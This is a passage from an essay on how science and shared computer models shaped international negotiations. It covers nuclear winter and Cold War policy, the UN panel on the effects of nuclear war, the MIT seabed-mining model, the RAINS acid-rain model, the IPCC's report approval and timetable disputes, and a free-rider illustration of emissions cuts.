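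Another RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985), concentrated on allies and foreign policy. Gertler pointed out that NATO countries would have one more reason to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. He thought the United States might have to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on enhanced-radiation warheads, which kill mainly by radiation. It might also have to intervene more in other nuclear-capable countries, since even a distant war could damage the world's climate. He stressed that both superpowers had to take the danger seriously. RAND researchers usually wrote such papers on their own time, so neither paper was an official recommendation.

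The Pentagon commissioned its own study from a consulting firm, the Palomar Corporation, which delivered a 73-page report in the summer of 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, Palomar found that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust each target or warhead would produce. The consultants suggested that missiles with one small warhead might be more useful than the ten-warhead MX. They also warned that trying to limit smoke for fear of nuclear winter could make it more tempting to try to kill the other side's leaders in a first strike, because an attack on a few command centres would need far fewer warheads than an attack on missile silos.

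The TTAPS city case had shown that smaller warheads alone would not prevent a nuclear winter. Planners would also have had to choose targets that burned less.

Missile defence had a similar weakness. Reagan wanted to stop "all or at least the bulk" of incoming missiles. If the Soviet Union fired 10,000 warheads and the defence destroyed nine out of ten, 1,000 would still get through, as many as in the city case. An American defence also would not stop American warheads from setting fire to Soviet cities, and the smoke would spread around the hemisphere. Reagan said in the interview that he was willing to "internationalize" the defence before deploying it, which might have dealt with this problem if Moscow had trusted him. The Palomar consultants added that smoke and dust could blind the system's sensors.

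Palomar's conclusions depended on how many explosions it would take to cause a nuclear winter. If a small war was enough, a threat to use even a few weapons would no longer be credible, because the country that used them might not survive. If only an enormous war was enough, planners could largely ignore the climate, since the bombs would already have destroyed both countries. Scientists could not say which was true, so strategists could assume whichever answer suited their policy.

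The Pentagon accepted the theory of nuclear winter as valid in March 1985, NBC News reported at the time. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), the defence secretary's report to Congress that month, included a policy section on deterrence, new weapons, arms reductions, missile defence and civil defence. Sagan had presented the finding as a challenge to the arms race, but the report placed it alongside the administration's existing programmes. Rueter and Kalil noted that the Pentagon had not adopted the ideas for cleaner weapons and targets. In 1988 it still wanted large warheads, and its plans still included attacks on cities. Rueter and Kalil also listed several prominent books on defence that did not mention nuclear winter, including Weinberger's memoir.

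### Did nuclear winter help to produce the treaties?

The historian Paul Rubinson has argued that the theory of nuclear winter mattered more in Moscow than in Washington. His article, reviewed by Knoblauch (2014), compares how scientists and activists used the theory to challenge both governments. In the Soviet Union, the dissident Vladimir Brodsky and an independent peace organisation, the Moscow Trust Group, publicised the danger in demonstrations. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism" even while promoting the theory abroad. Rubinson argues that Soviet officials kept their own public uninformed, which strengthened the belief that the state cared nothing for its people. The CIA analysts did find some coverage in the domestic media, most of it presenting the Soviet Union as the leader of a crusade for peace.

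Brodsky's protests show that opponents of the Soviet system found the theory useful, but the protests do not connect it to a treaty. Rubinson makes that connection by relying on leaders such as Gorbachev having listened to the scientists. He lists nuclear winter among the causes of the end of the Cold War, along with human rights, democracy, glasnost and mutually assured destruction. The claim is modest and plausible, but it is difficult to test without an estimate of how much each cause contributed.

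Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, concluded that nuclear winter was scientifically plausible but did little to shape policy. He had earlier argued that the Reagan administration co-opted the theory to promote deterrence and SDI. This fits Reagan's interview and the lack of change at the Pentagon. As Knoblauch points out, Sagan had plenty of publicity. Tens of millions of Americans had heard him describe nuclear winter on television in November 1983, but Congress largely ignored him.

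Velikhov is the most likely link between the research and Soviet policy. He was the main promoter of Soviet work on nuclear winter, and Gorbachev brought him into his inner circle of advisers after the Geneva summit of November 1985. In his Boston Review essay, Zubok gives Western scientists and the nuclear freeze movement some credit for Gorbachev's views. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise argues that critics of the arms race influenced American officials. But nuclear winter was one of many arguments those critics used, and its influence is hard to separate from that of the others.

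The terms of the treaties do not suggest that nuclear winter shaped them. In the INF talks, Gorbachev accepted an American proposal that Zubok dates to 1982, before TTAPS. Moscow wanted the American Pershing missiles out of Western Europe because they could reach their targets so quickly that it feared a surprise attack, and that fear would have been just as strong without the prospect of nuclear winter. START left each side with thousands of long-range warheads, far above Sagan's rough threshold of a few hundred explosions over cities. If fear of crossing that threshold had driven the negotiations, at least one side would probably have pressed for a limit close to it.

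Soviet leaders also had less to learn from the finding than Sagan may have hoped. They had been saying for more than 20 years that nuclear war would be an unprecedented disaster, and the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win one, yet they kept building weapons. Zubok thinks the decisive change was Gorbachev's wish to reform his country, supported by budget pressure, the shock of Chernobyl and his growing trust in Western leaders. Nuclear winter probably strengthened Gorbachev's existing dislike of nuclear weapons and gave his scientific advisers another argument for disarmament. The public evidence does not show that it changed either government's negotiating position.

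### The new United Nations panel

In 1988 the United Nations accepted without dissent its first study of the climatic effects of nuclear war, as Thomas Malone recalls in *Nuclear winter*, an article for *The Scientist*. A proposal by Ireland and New Zealand for another study, by a new expert panel, met more resistance when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on it on 1 November 2024. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), 144 states, including China, voted for it, and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained.

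France and Britain reportedly lobbied other NATO members to oppose the new study, but none did. The vote alone does not show why a government opposed it. Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for disarmament, considers the opposition proof that these governments know how terrible the effects would be and want to hide them. But a government might also consider the study unnecessary, or expect campaigners to use it against nuclear deterrence whatever the scientists found. China has a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so it may have less to lose from a study that makes their use look suicidal.

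On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel on the effects of nuclear war. Its 21 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a mandate that ranges from climate and radiation to farming, public health and the world economy, over periods from days to decades after a war. The panel must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

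The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and one from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing may find it harder to dismiss a report that these two have helped to write. None of the members works at a Russian institution, but one of them, Georgiy Stenchikov, ran the Soviet calculations with Aleksandrov in 1983 and later moved abroad.

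## Shared computer models in the seabed mining and acid rain negotiations

Negotiators on deep-sea mining and acid rain each had a computer model they could use to compare drafts of a treaty. Scientists had used nuclear winter models to show governments how bad a war might be, but delegates could not use those models to compare drafts. In the late 1970s, rich and developing countries used a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to see how different charges on deep-sea mining would affect a mining company's profits. In the early 1990s, European governments used a model called RAINS to work out how far each country should cut the sulphur pollution that causes acid rain.

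### The dispute over seabed payments

Potato-sized lumps called manganese nodules, which also contain nickel, copper and cobalt, lie on parts of the deep Pacific floor. In the 1970s a few consortia, mostly from rich countries, were developing the technology to collect them. The nodules lay beyond any country's waters, and developing countries wanted a share of the income from mining them.

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which began in 1973, had to write the rules for seabed mining. Gorham (1978) wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that by early 1978 countries had made considerable progress on shipping and fishing but could not agree on how to allocate the seabed minerals. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which now regulates this mining, describes the mining provisions as the most difficult part of the convention to negotiate.

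A mining company could pay the international community a fixed fee in advance, a royalty on the metal it sold, or a share of its profits. The fixed fee would be certain income for the recipients, but it would cost the company money even if the mine failed. Nobody had ever run a seabed mine, so nobody knew how much any of these charges would bring in or how much a company could afford. The delegates and the companies shared most of this uncertainty, though the companies knew more about their own costs.

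### What the MIT model calculated

J. D. Nyhart's group at MIT built a model of a hypothetical seabed mine. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling 1978) described the model for companies and officials, and listed negotiators among the people it could help. The mine would lift 3 million tons of nodules a year from a depth of 18,000 feet and ship them 1,750 nautical miles to port. If a user changed the depth, the model recalculated the pumps, the pipes and their cost. It then calculated the annual cash flow, the taxes and the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the venture would break even.

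In the baseline, the company would spend about $560 million before it sold any metal, $493 million of it on ships, plant and equipment. Running the mine would cost about $100 million a year, and sales would bring in $258 million, two-thirds of it from nickel. With half the money borrowed, the return was 18.1 per cent. The table shows what happened when the MIT group changed one assumption at a time.

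| Change from the baseline | Rate of return |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| Construction costs 25% higher | 15.0% |
| Operating costs 25% higher | 15.1% |
| No borrowing | 15.4% |
| Two-year delay between investing and mining | 13.0% |
| Nickel price 25% lower | 12.8% |
| Total revenue 25% lower | 9.5% |

Doelling was reassured that most of the investment was for a processing plant on land, presumably similar to existing ones. Ratiner, a lawyer for companies considering seabed mining, was less confident, because nobody had ever extracted metals commercially from this kind of ore.

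### How the delegations moved

The best-known account of the model's influence is in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation guide by Roger Fisher and William Ury. India, speaking for the developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million for each mine site, and the United States wanted no initial fee at all. The model showed the Indian delegate how much harm such a large fee would do, since it was due years before the mine earned anything, and he agreed to reconsider. It also showed the Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too.

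Fisher and Ury seem to exaggerate when they say the $60 million fee would have made mining virtually impossible. Based on Doelling's net present values, paying $60 million at the start, with no tax relief, would have lowered the return from 18 to about 15 per cent. A 25 per cent overrun in construction costs would have lowered it by the same amount. The fee may have looked worse when combined with the royalties and profit shares that developing countries also wanted.

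*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) explains why a model can help break such a deadlock. Sebenius had taken part in the talks and compared them with three other negotiations that used models. A delegate who changes position because of a calculation has been "convinced" and does not have to "concede" anything to an opponent. Negotiators can also test a proposal on a model before anyone commits to it. In August 1979, for example, Sebenius and one of the MIT model's builders analysed a Norwegian proposal on payments in an informal paper for the conference.

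The 1982 convention set an application fee of $500,000 and an annual fee of $1 million, far below the Indian figure. Once mining began, a company could choose to pay a royalty alone, or a lower royalty plus a share of its profits. That share started at 35 per cent and could reach 70 per cent on the most profitable part of a successful mine's income. Such a scale suits both a government that expects seabed mines to be very profitable and a company that fears a poor return, because the company pays a high rate on large profits and little if its return is poor.

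These terms match what delegates could learn from the model, which is fairly good evidence that the model influenced them. But much of the evidence comes from people with a reason to favor this account. Fisher and Ury were promoting negotiation by objective standards, and Sebenius worked on the analysis himself.

Despite the agreement on payments, the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy were among the countries that rejected the new seabed regime in 1982. Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, look for the reason in how the regime would make decisions and how much power each state would have over them. A model of one mine's profits was little help with that question. Sebenius himself warned that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

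### The mines that never opened

The MIT group kept revising its forecast. In *Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties*, Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1982) expected the preparations for a mine to take 15 years instead of 10. In *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture*, Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1984) put the capital cost at $1.12 billion and the start of production at about 1991. Part of the increase in cost was due to inflation, since most of the original data dated from 1975–76. The group admitted that "no one knows with confidence what a deep ocean mining project will cost". It now expected a return of 9.2 per cent after inflation, with a range from −6 per cent in the pessimistic case to 22 per cent in the optimistic one.

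Even 1991 was much too early a date for commercial-scale deep-sea mining. An ocean campaigner quoted in CleanTechnica's *Seabed Mining Meets Reality* (2025) said there was still none anywhere in the world. Governments were still negotiating the rules in March 2026, according to *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining* (Berman, Owley and Broad, 2026).

GAO (1982), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that investment in seabed mining had declined markedly, mainly because the industry thought the draft convention protected it too little. But American companies still did not open a mine even though the United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 and stayed out of the convention. Another estimate of the time, *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture*, had already found the likely return on an investment of almost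 $1.5 billion unsatisfactory.

In 1994 governments rewrote the mining terms, dropping the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits meant to protect mines on land in developing countries. They also dropped the detailed payment schedule that delegates had worked out in the 1970s and left the Seabed Authority to design a new one. The Authority later hired an MIT group to model the choices again, and *Development of an Economic Model* (Field, Muñoz-Royo and Peacock, 2019) describes the result.

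A wrong forecast can still help negotiators if the part they rely on is right. Delegates needed to know that a dollar paid before production hurts a company more than a dollar paid out of later profits, which is true whatever the price of nickel. *Climate Treaties and Models* (Parson 1994) reports a similar argument by analysts of climate policy, who valued models more for insight into causes and effects than for particular numbers. The sliding profit share also allowed for error, because payments would have adjusted to whatever the mines earned.

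The model was much less helpful in predicting whether there would soon be any profits to share. Delegates spent years negotiating how to divide income that never came. With a more pessimistic forecast, they might have left the details for later, as governments did in 1994. The payment terms helped the conference finish a text, but no mine ever operated under them.

### From power stations to lakes

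Acid rain was already doing visible damage when modellers began work on it. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil can travel hundreds of kilometres and come down as acid in another country, where it kills fish and damages forests. In 1985 governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain each agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did this without an integrated model.

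Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria, began building the RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) model in 1983. Scientific organisations in East and West jointly funded the institute. The researchers used each country's energy use to calculate its sulphur emissions and the cost of reducing them. They then estimated where the wind would carry the sulphur and how much would fall in each area, and compared that amount with what the local soil and water could tolerate.

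This limit is called the critical load. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines it as the highest yearly deposition at which long-term harm to natural ecosystems is unlikely. It varies widely from place to place because limestone soils neutralise acid and granite soils do not. Northern Europe is more sensitive than the south, and the prevailing south-westerly wind carries pollution towards the north.

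In simplified form, the deposition *D* at place *j* is the sum of what arrives from every country *i*:

*D*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>ij</sub> *E*<sub>i</sub>

Here *E*<sub>i</sub> is the country's emissions and *t*<sub>ij</sub> is the fraction of them that falls on place *j*. Users could run the calculation forwards, from energy use to damage, or backwards. Alcamo, Amann and colleagues (1988) explain in *Acidification in Europe* that a user could set an environmental target and have the model calculate the best distribution of cuts.

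Suppose that countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and that 20 per cent of A's emissions and 5 per cent of B's fall on a group of lakes. The lakes receive 25 units, but their critical load is 15. If both countries cut emissions by 40 per cent, they remove 80 units in total and the lakes receive 15. If A alone cuts by half, the lakes also receive 15, but A removes only 50 units and B none. The second plan is cheaper overall if each unit costs the same to remove, but A will probably consider it unfair.

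### How sulphur cuts became unequal

Before the talks on a new protocol, negotiators had been set on another uniform cut, this time of 60 per cent. Hordijk and Amann (2007) report in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* that sample calculations with RAINS slowly convinced the negotiators that targeted cuts would protect more of the environment and cost several billion euros a year less. The scientists also came to see why politicians liked equal percentages, which look fair and don't put one country's industry at a disadvantage.

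In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. Hordijk and Amann say this scenario became the basis of the 1994 protocol "with minor alterations".

Those alterations mattered to the countries that wanted them. Under the protocol, Germany had to cut its sulphur emissions by 83 per cent from their 1980 level by 2000, while Britain had to cut its own by only 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010. Governments also promised to respect critical loads only in the long term, as far as possible and without excessive costs. They could use the model to find the cheapest cuts that would protect the lakes, but they still bargained over how much each would pay and how soon.

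The protocol opened for signature in Oslo in June 1994 and entered into force in August 1998. It has 28 signatories and 29 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994).

The change from equal to unequal cuts is strong evidence that RAINS mattered, because the new terms followed the model's logic and departed from what negotiators had first planned. It is weaker evidence that a shared model can influence rival states, because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist before IIASA ran the 1992 scenarios, and the agreement the two blocs reached during the Cold War was made without the model. Hordijk and Amann are also describing their own work. They report that European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60 per cent over 20 years, but they attribute part of the reduction to changes in energy use, some of which would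 have happened without a protocol.

### Why opposed delegations accepted the models

IIASA was easier for both sides to trust than MIT. Its modellers came from many countries, and Hordijk and Amann think negotiators would have been suspicious of results from only Russian or only Swedish researchers. By 1982 the MIT project was receiving money from the US Commerce Department and the State Department's Law of the Sea Office, so a party to the talks was helping to pay for it. But its builders could say that they had made more than three-quarters of their cost estimates without the mining consortia, and that they had asked the consortia, banks, other universities and government agencies to review drafts.

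Delegates could check the assumptions behind both models. Doelling's description lists almost 200 starting values for the mine, down to the price of a single pipe coupling, and a user who disagreed could change nearly all of them. IIASA reviewed the input data with each country in separate sessions. A government that helped correct its own figures had less reason to reject the result, and the process gave the model some of the legitimacy that good science alone does not provide.

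Opposing delegations could also use each model to answer their own questions. India learned from the seabed mining model how much damage a large fee would do, and the United States learned from it that a smaller fee was affordable. European governments could examine the consequences of a proposal without having to accept it. When they turned to a wider range of pollutants, including those that form ozone, they took one scenario as a guide. According to UNECE (1999), the UN body that hosted the talks, they understood that it "did not bind the Parties" to any particular emission limits.

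Sharing one model also kept the delegations from arguing over several. The International Seabed Authority (2022) compared four recent models of seabed mining and found that they were similar in design but gave very different results. With four models, each delegation could have picked the one that suited it. The disadvantage of sharing a model is that everyone makes the same mistake, as happened when predicting the opening date of the first mine.

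Little of this may work between military rivals, because the stakes in these negotiations were much lower. A typical seabed mine was expected to earn $258 million a year, and sulphur controls cost European countries billions, but no government thought that a bad deal would leave it open to attack. Participants could share data on power stations and pumps without showing an enemy how to defeat them. A state that overpaid in one round could hope to do better in the next.

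This objection is right about the data. RAINS would have been useless if governments had treated their emissions as military secrets, and the 1988 nuclear test experiment shows how hard rivals must work to measure one thing without revealing others. The objection is less convincing about the subject matter, because the stakes of a technical question can change. *A Global Politics Perspective on Deep-Sea Mining* describes critical minerals as vital to both civilian and military technology, and as part of the US-China rivalry. Beijing would probably be more suspicious of an American university's forecast of seabed profits today than the developing countries were in 1979, even if the university published every assumption.

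## How governments agree on climate science through the IPCC

European governments came to trust the RAINS model of acid rain partly because they could check the figures for their own countries. In climate science, governments went further and set up their own body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It has 195 member countries and does no new research. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the IPCC's closed sessions, hundreds of volunteer scientists assess thousands of published papers for the panel.

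### Why governments wanted their own panel

After the Villach meeting of 1985, much of the international advice on climate change came from a small group of scientists who answered to no government. In the United States, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were open to a treaty, while the Energy Department doubted the Villach findings and disliked that scientists had reached them without an official mandate. An intergovernmental panel suited both sides because it allowed work on climate change to continue and gave governments a say in the conclusions.

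The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recounts that its mandate covered the science, the effects of warming, possible responses and what a future convention might contain. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former IPCC vice-chair quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal, credits the panel's creation to an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The Cold War rivals shared the work from the start. A British scientist chaired the working group on climate science, a Soviet scientist chaired the group on impacts, and an American official chaired the group on responses.

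The question of how much the Earth would warm suited a joint study. Governments had very different interests in the answer, but none of them had a secret estimate.

### From outline to approved summary

Each report begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and governments negotiate it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses from the nominees based on expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes.

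The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. They must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do. For the 2021 report on climate science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and dealt with 78,007 comments. Governments also comment on a final draft of the Summary for Policymakers before they meet to approve it.

At the approval session, which can last a week or two, delegates go through the summary line by line with the lead authors. If a delegation objects to a sentence, delegates and authors look for wording that everyone can accept, often in a smaller group outside the hall. They do not vote, so one determined government can hold up a sentence for hours. The authors can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. Delegates can therefore shorten, qualify or block a true sentence, but they have much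 less power to insert a false one.

Governments accept the chapters behind the summary, which run to thousands of pages, as a whole, without editing them. The authors then make any changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary. This step caused a scandal in 1996, when Frederick Seitz, a physicist who doubted the case for action on climate change, accused Ben Santer, a lead author, of corrupting the review by revising his chapter after the governments had met. Santer had followed the rules and was responding to comments from reviewers and delegates, but it looked to outsiders as if politicians had edited the science.

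### What "likely" means

Since 2001, IPCC authors have used ordinary words to mean fixed ranges of probability. On the current scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, "extremely likely" at least 95 and "virtually certain" at least 99. "Unlikely" means at most 33 per cent. Authors rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence they have and how well it agrees. They usually give a probability only when they have fairly high confidence in the evidence behind it.

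The fixed terms make it harder for a delegation to weaken a finding unnoticed, since changing "very likely" to "likely" lowers the stated probability. They also let readers follow a finding through successive reports. The table shows how the finding on the human share in global warming changed, along with the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

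| Report | Human influence on warming | Stated probability | Climate sensitivity | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming could still be largely natural | – | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 1995 | "Discernible" on the balance of evidence | – | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% | 1.5–4.5°C | – |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most warming since mid-century | over 90% | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
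| 2013 | Humans extremely likely the dominant cause since mid-century | over 95% | 1.5–4.5°C | – |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate | stated as fact | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The IPCC's First Assessment Report said in 1990 that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect would probably take a decade or more. The 2021 report's best estimate was that humans had warmed the Earth's surface by 1.07°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, almost exactly the warming that instruments had recorded. It called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate. This is a weaker claim than the one to which earlier reports had assigned probabilities, that humans caused most of the warming, but the estimate of 1.07°C leaves little room for any other cause.

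Agreement on sensitivity came more slowly. The range was no narrower in 2013 than in 1990. To see why it matters, take *S* as the climate sensitivity and *C*/*C*<sub>0</sub> as the ratio of today's carbon dioxide to the pre-industrial level. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is roughly

Δ*T* = *S* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* / *C*<sub>0</sub>)

Carbon dioxide is now about 50 per cent above its pre-industrial level, and log<sub>2</sub>(1.5) is 0.585. The 1990 range therefore implies 0.9 to 2.6°C of eventual warming, and the 2021 range implies 1.5 to 2.3°C.

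The 2013 report lowered the bottom of the range because some studies of recent warming pointed to a less sensitive climate, and it gave no best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed. The 2021 report combined the temperature record with evidence from past climates and a better understanding of clouds, rather than relying on the newest climate models alone, several of which gave a sensitivity above 5°C. Its range is only "likely", so the true value could lie outside it.

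### What delegations remove

At the IPCC's 1995 meeting in Madrid, the scientists' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after long argument delegates settled on "discernible". This weakened the claim, but it was still the IPCC's first finding that humans were probably already changing the climate.

Delegates cut far more in Berlin in 2014, when they approved the summary on ways to limit emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had removed nearly three-quarters of the text on that subject. Delegates removed any passage that made even one government uncomfortable. They also cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, which would have drawn attention to the rapid growth in emissions from middle-income countries such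 as China. The deleted material stayed in the longer report, which few ministers would read.

Governments were willing to approve findings about temperature but removed findings that could affect who would have to cut emissions.

Governments can also try to keep a subject out of a report before it is written. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) describes a post by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, who complained that delegates negotiating report outlines in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025 had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents. Deleting a term from an outline may affect what the report's authors look for, though they can still discuss the subject.

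Some critics think that the search for consensus makes the IPCC understate the danger. Their best-known example is its 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because there was too little published research to estimate it, so readers could easily take 59 centimetres as a ceiling. The historian Naomi Oreskes and several colleagues later argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

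In this case the caution came from the scientists rather than the delegates, so abolishing line-by-line approval would not have prevented it. The IPCC's most notorious mistake was an overstatement, in the part of the report that governments do not check line by line. A chapter in the 2007 assessment wrongly said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim its author team had taken from a source that was not peer-reviewed. Bommasani notes that after the resulting controversy, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures.

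Defenders of government approval accept losing some detail because governments find it awkward to disown a text they have approved. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), a German news agency report, describes the approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. An oil exporter that spent a week arguing over a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign activists. But approval can commit governments to very little, as four of them showed in 2018.

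### The 2018 dispute over one verb

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a report on warming of 1.5°C. They approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference needed consensus, so it welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it.

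American officials said that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it. They had already declared in October that accepting it at the IPCC did not mean endorsing its findings. The four governments had let the text through as a summary of science, but resisted once it was about to become a basis for negotiating emissions.

### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments are currently disputing when the IPCC's next three main reports should appear. In late 2028 they are due to review progress under the Paris Agreement, and the reports could feed into that review if they appear in time. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on climate science, said that delegates usually agree such timetables in "a matter of minutes", according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report. This time governments failed to agree at six meetings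 in a row between January 2024 and October 2026.

At the sixth, in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced their proposals to four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
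| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four options, the report on climate science would appear in the spring of 2028. Countries disagree only about the timing of the other two reports, which cover adaptation, finance and emissions cuts and so have more to do with who should pay.

Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and several others want those two reports in 2029. They say that scientists in poorer countries need time to publish research and take part in the reviews, and that tying the reports to a negotiation would compromise the IPCC's independence. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". The concern about participation is reasonable, since authors are unpaid and many have to take time off from other jobs.

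But the group of Least Developed Countries, whose scientists have some of the fewest resources, wants the reports in time for 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, Zambia suggested keeping the earlier dates and protecting participation in other ways, such as keeping review periods from overlapping. Long disputes also exclude poorer countries. The Hangzhou meeting ran more than 30 hours over, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. The participation argument therefore does not explain the whole dispute, and some oil exporters and fast-growing emitters probably also want to avoid new findings that would strengthen demands on them in 2028. Russia's economy ministry called that interpretation a "deliberate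 misrepresentation".

Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) said this left the IPCC facing a "serious funding crisis". Governments approved money for 2027 at a virtual session that ended on 4 December 2026. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* cites a French diplomatic source who said that opponents of the 2028 dates first proposed a partial budget, but gave up when China joined the majority. China had earlier sided with the countries asking for more time, so it was evidently willing to delay the reports but not to stop the work.

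The governments put off the decision on the timetable again, until a March 2027 meeting in Singapore. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the dates before the end of 2026. He called the December result encouraging. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Vautard thought the IPCC's announcement was "optimistic", even "misleading", and said that work would continue under very difficult conditions.

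### The American withdrawal

When the timetable dispute began, the United States wanted a faster schedule. Indian officials complained in January 2024 that rich countries "led by the US" were trying to shorten the timetable, according to the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. A year later the Trump administration kept its officials from attending the plenary session in Hangzhou, the first the United States had missed since 1988. The United States also missed the next session, in Lima.

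On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies, including the UN climate convention. The IPCC is not a treaty, so it has no formal procedure for leaving. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The administration had largely done this already. In October 2026 Reuters still described the United States as having quit.

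The United States had supplied about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, but it gave nothing in 2025. NASA also ended its contract to run the support office for the working group on cutting emissions. When Trump cut the American contribution in 2017, other countries made up the difference, but in 2025 the IPCC was already warning of an accelerating decline in donations.

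American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at US institutions across the three upcoming reports, although the US government had nominated none of them. The US Academic Alliance for the IPCC explains in *USAA-IPCC* that universities with observer status can nominate experts directly. Charities help with travel costs.

As long as the US government stays away from the IPCC, it will have no say over the wording of the summaries, while China will be able to argue over every line. A future American president who dislikes a finding will also be able to point out that the United States never approved it.

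## Why agreement on climate science did not bring agreement on emissions

In 2021 every government in the IPCC accepted that humans have warmed the climate. In 2025 the world still emitted greenhouse gases equal to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as in 2024. Governments could believe all of the science and still not cut their emissions, though some may privately doubt it.

### Ten countries that agree on everything

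Suppose ten equal countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each pays 3 and receives 10. But a country gets back only 1 from its own cut, so it is better off by 2 if it doesn't cut, whatever the others do.

| Other countries that cut | Result for a country that cuts | Result for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
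| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

If every government reasons this way, none of them cuts emissions, and each of the ten ends up with 0 instead of 7. The bargaining range is wide, but each country's first choice is for the others to make a deal without it.
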